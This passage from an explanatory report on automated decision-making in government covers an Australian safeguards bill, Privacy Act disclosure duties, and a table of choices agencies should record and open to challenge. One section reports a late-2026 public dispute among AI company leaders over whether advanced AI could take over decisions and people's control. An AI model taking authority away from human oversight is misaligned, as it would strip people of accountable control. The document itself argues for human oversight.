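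Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a competing bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main provisions. Agencies would have to assess risks before automating, tell people when an automated decision affected them and explain the decision. They generally could not automate discretionary judgements, and humans would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The Ombudsman could audit systems, and a public register would list them. The bill remains a proposal, and the government is developing its own rules.

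From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). This duty applies even if a human reviews the decisions, so it covers more systems than Article 22 does, but it requires only disclosure.

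### The dispute among AI companies

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to machines. The argument began with an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios reported some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

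Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of people's work. A single allocation program may check that a payslip shows £1,150, which is ordinary work, and then immediately decide whether a loan counts as income, which is part of governing.

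### What to record before launch

*Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, argues that government systems behind consequential decisions must be "interpretable, explainable and auditable". For an allocation system, that includes being able to trace who made each choice. The agency should put a name, post and date beside every row below. If it cannot, the choice was probably a default, and someone with the right authority should make it before launch.

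| Choice | What the agency should record | How people can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who chose it, which alternatives they rejected, and whom each would have selected | A public consultation before launch, and a vote by elected members at a fixed review date |
| Weights | Who set each one, which factors count for nothing, and how the order changes under other defensible weights | A public tool for trying other weights on invented cases, and a committee that must answer objections |
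| Cut-off | Who set the relative cost of the two errors, and whether staff numbers changed the result | A yearly public hearing with error rates for each group |
| Legal reading | Each disputed term, the reading chosen, the alternatives, and the lawyer who approved it | An appeal to a tribunal or court, with the reading stated in the decision letter |
| Facts | Which source prevails in a conflict, and who decided this | New evidence from the claimant, before the decision takes effect and on appeal |
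| Human review | What reviewers can see and change, their time per case, and their results on cases with known answers | A request for a second reviewer who has not seen the first decision |
| Later changes | Who may alter the model, its instructions or the code, and which tests they must repeat | A public log of changes, and an outside auditor who can rerun the tests |
| Known errors | Who must suspend the system, find everyone affected and reopen their cases | A complaint to an ombudsman, which any claimant or adviser can make on behalf of a group |
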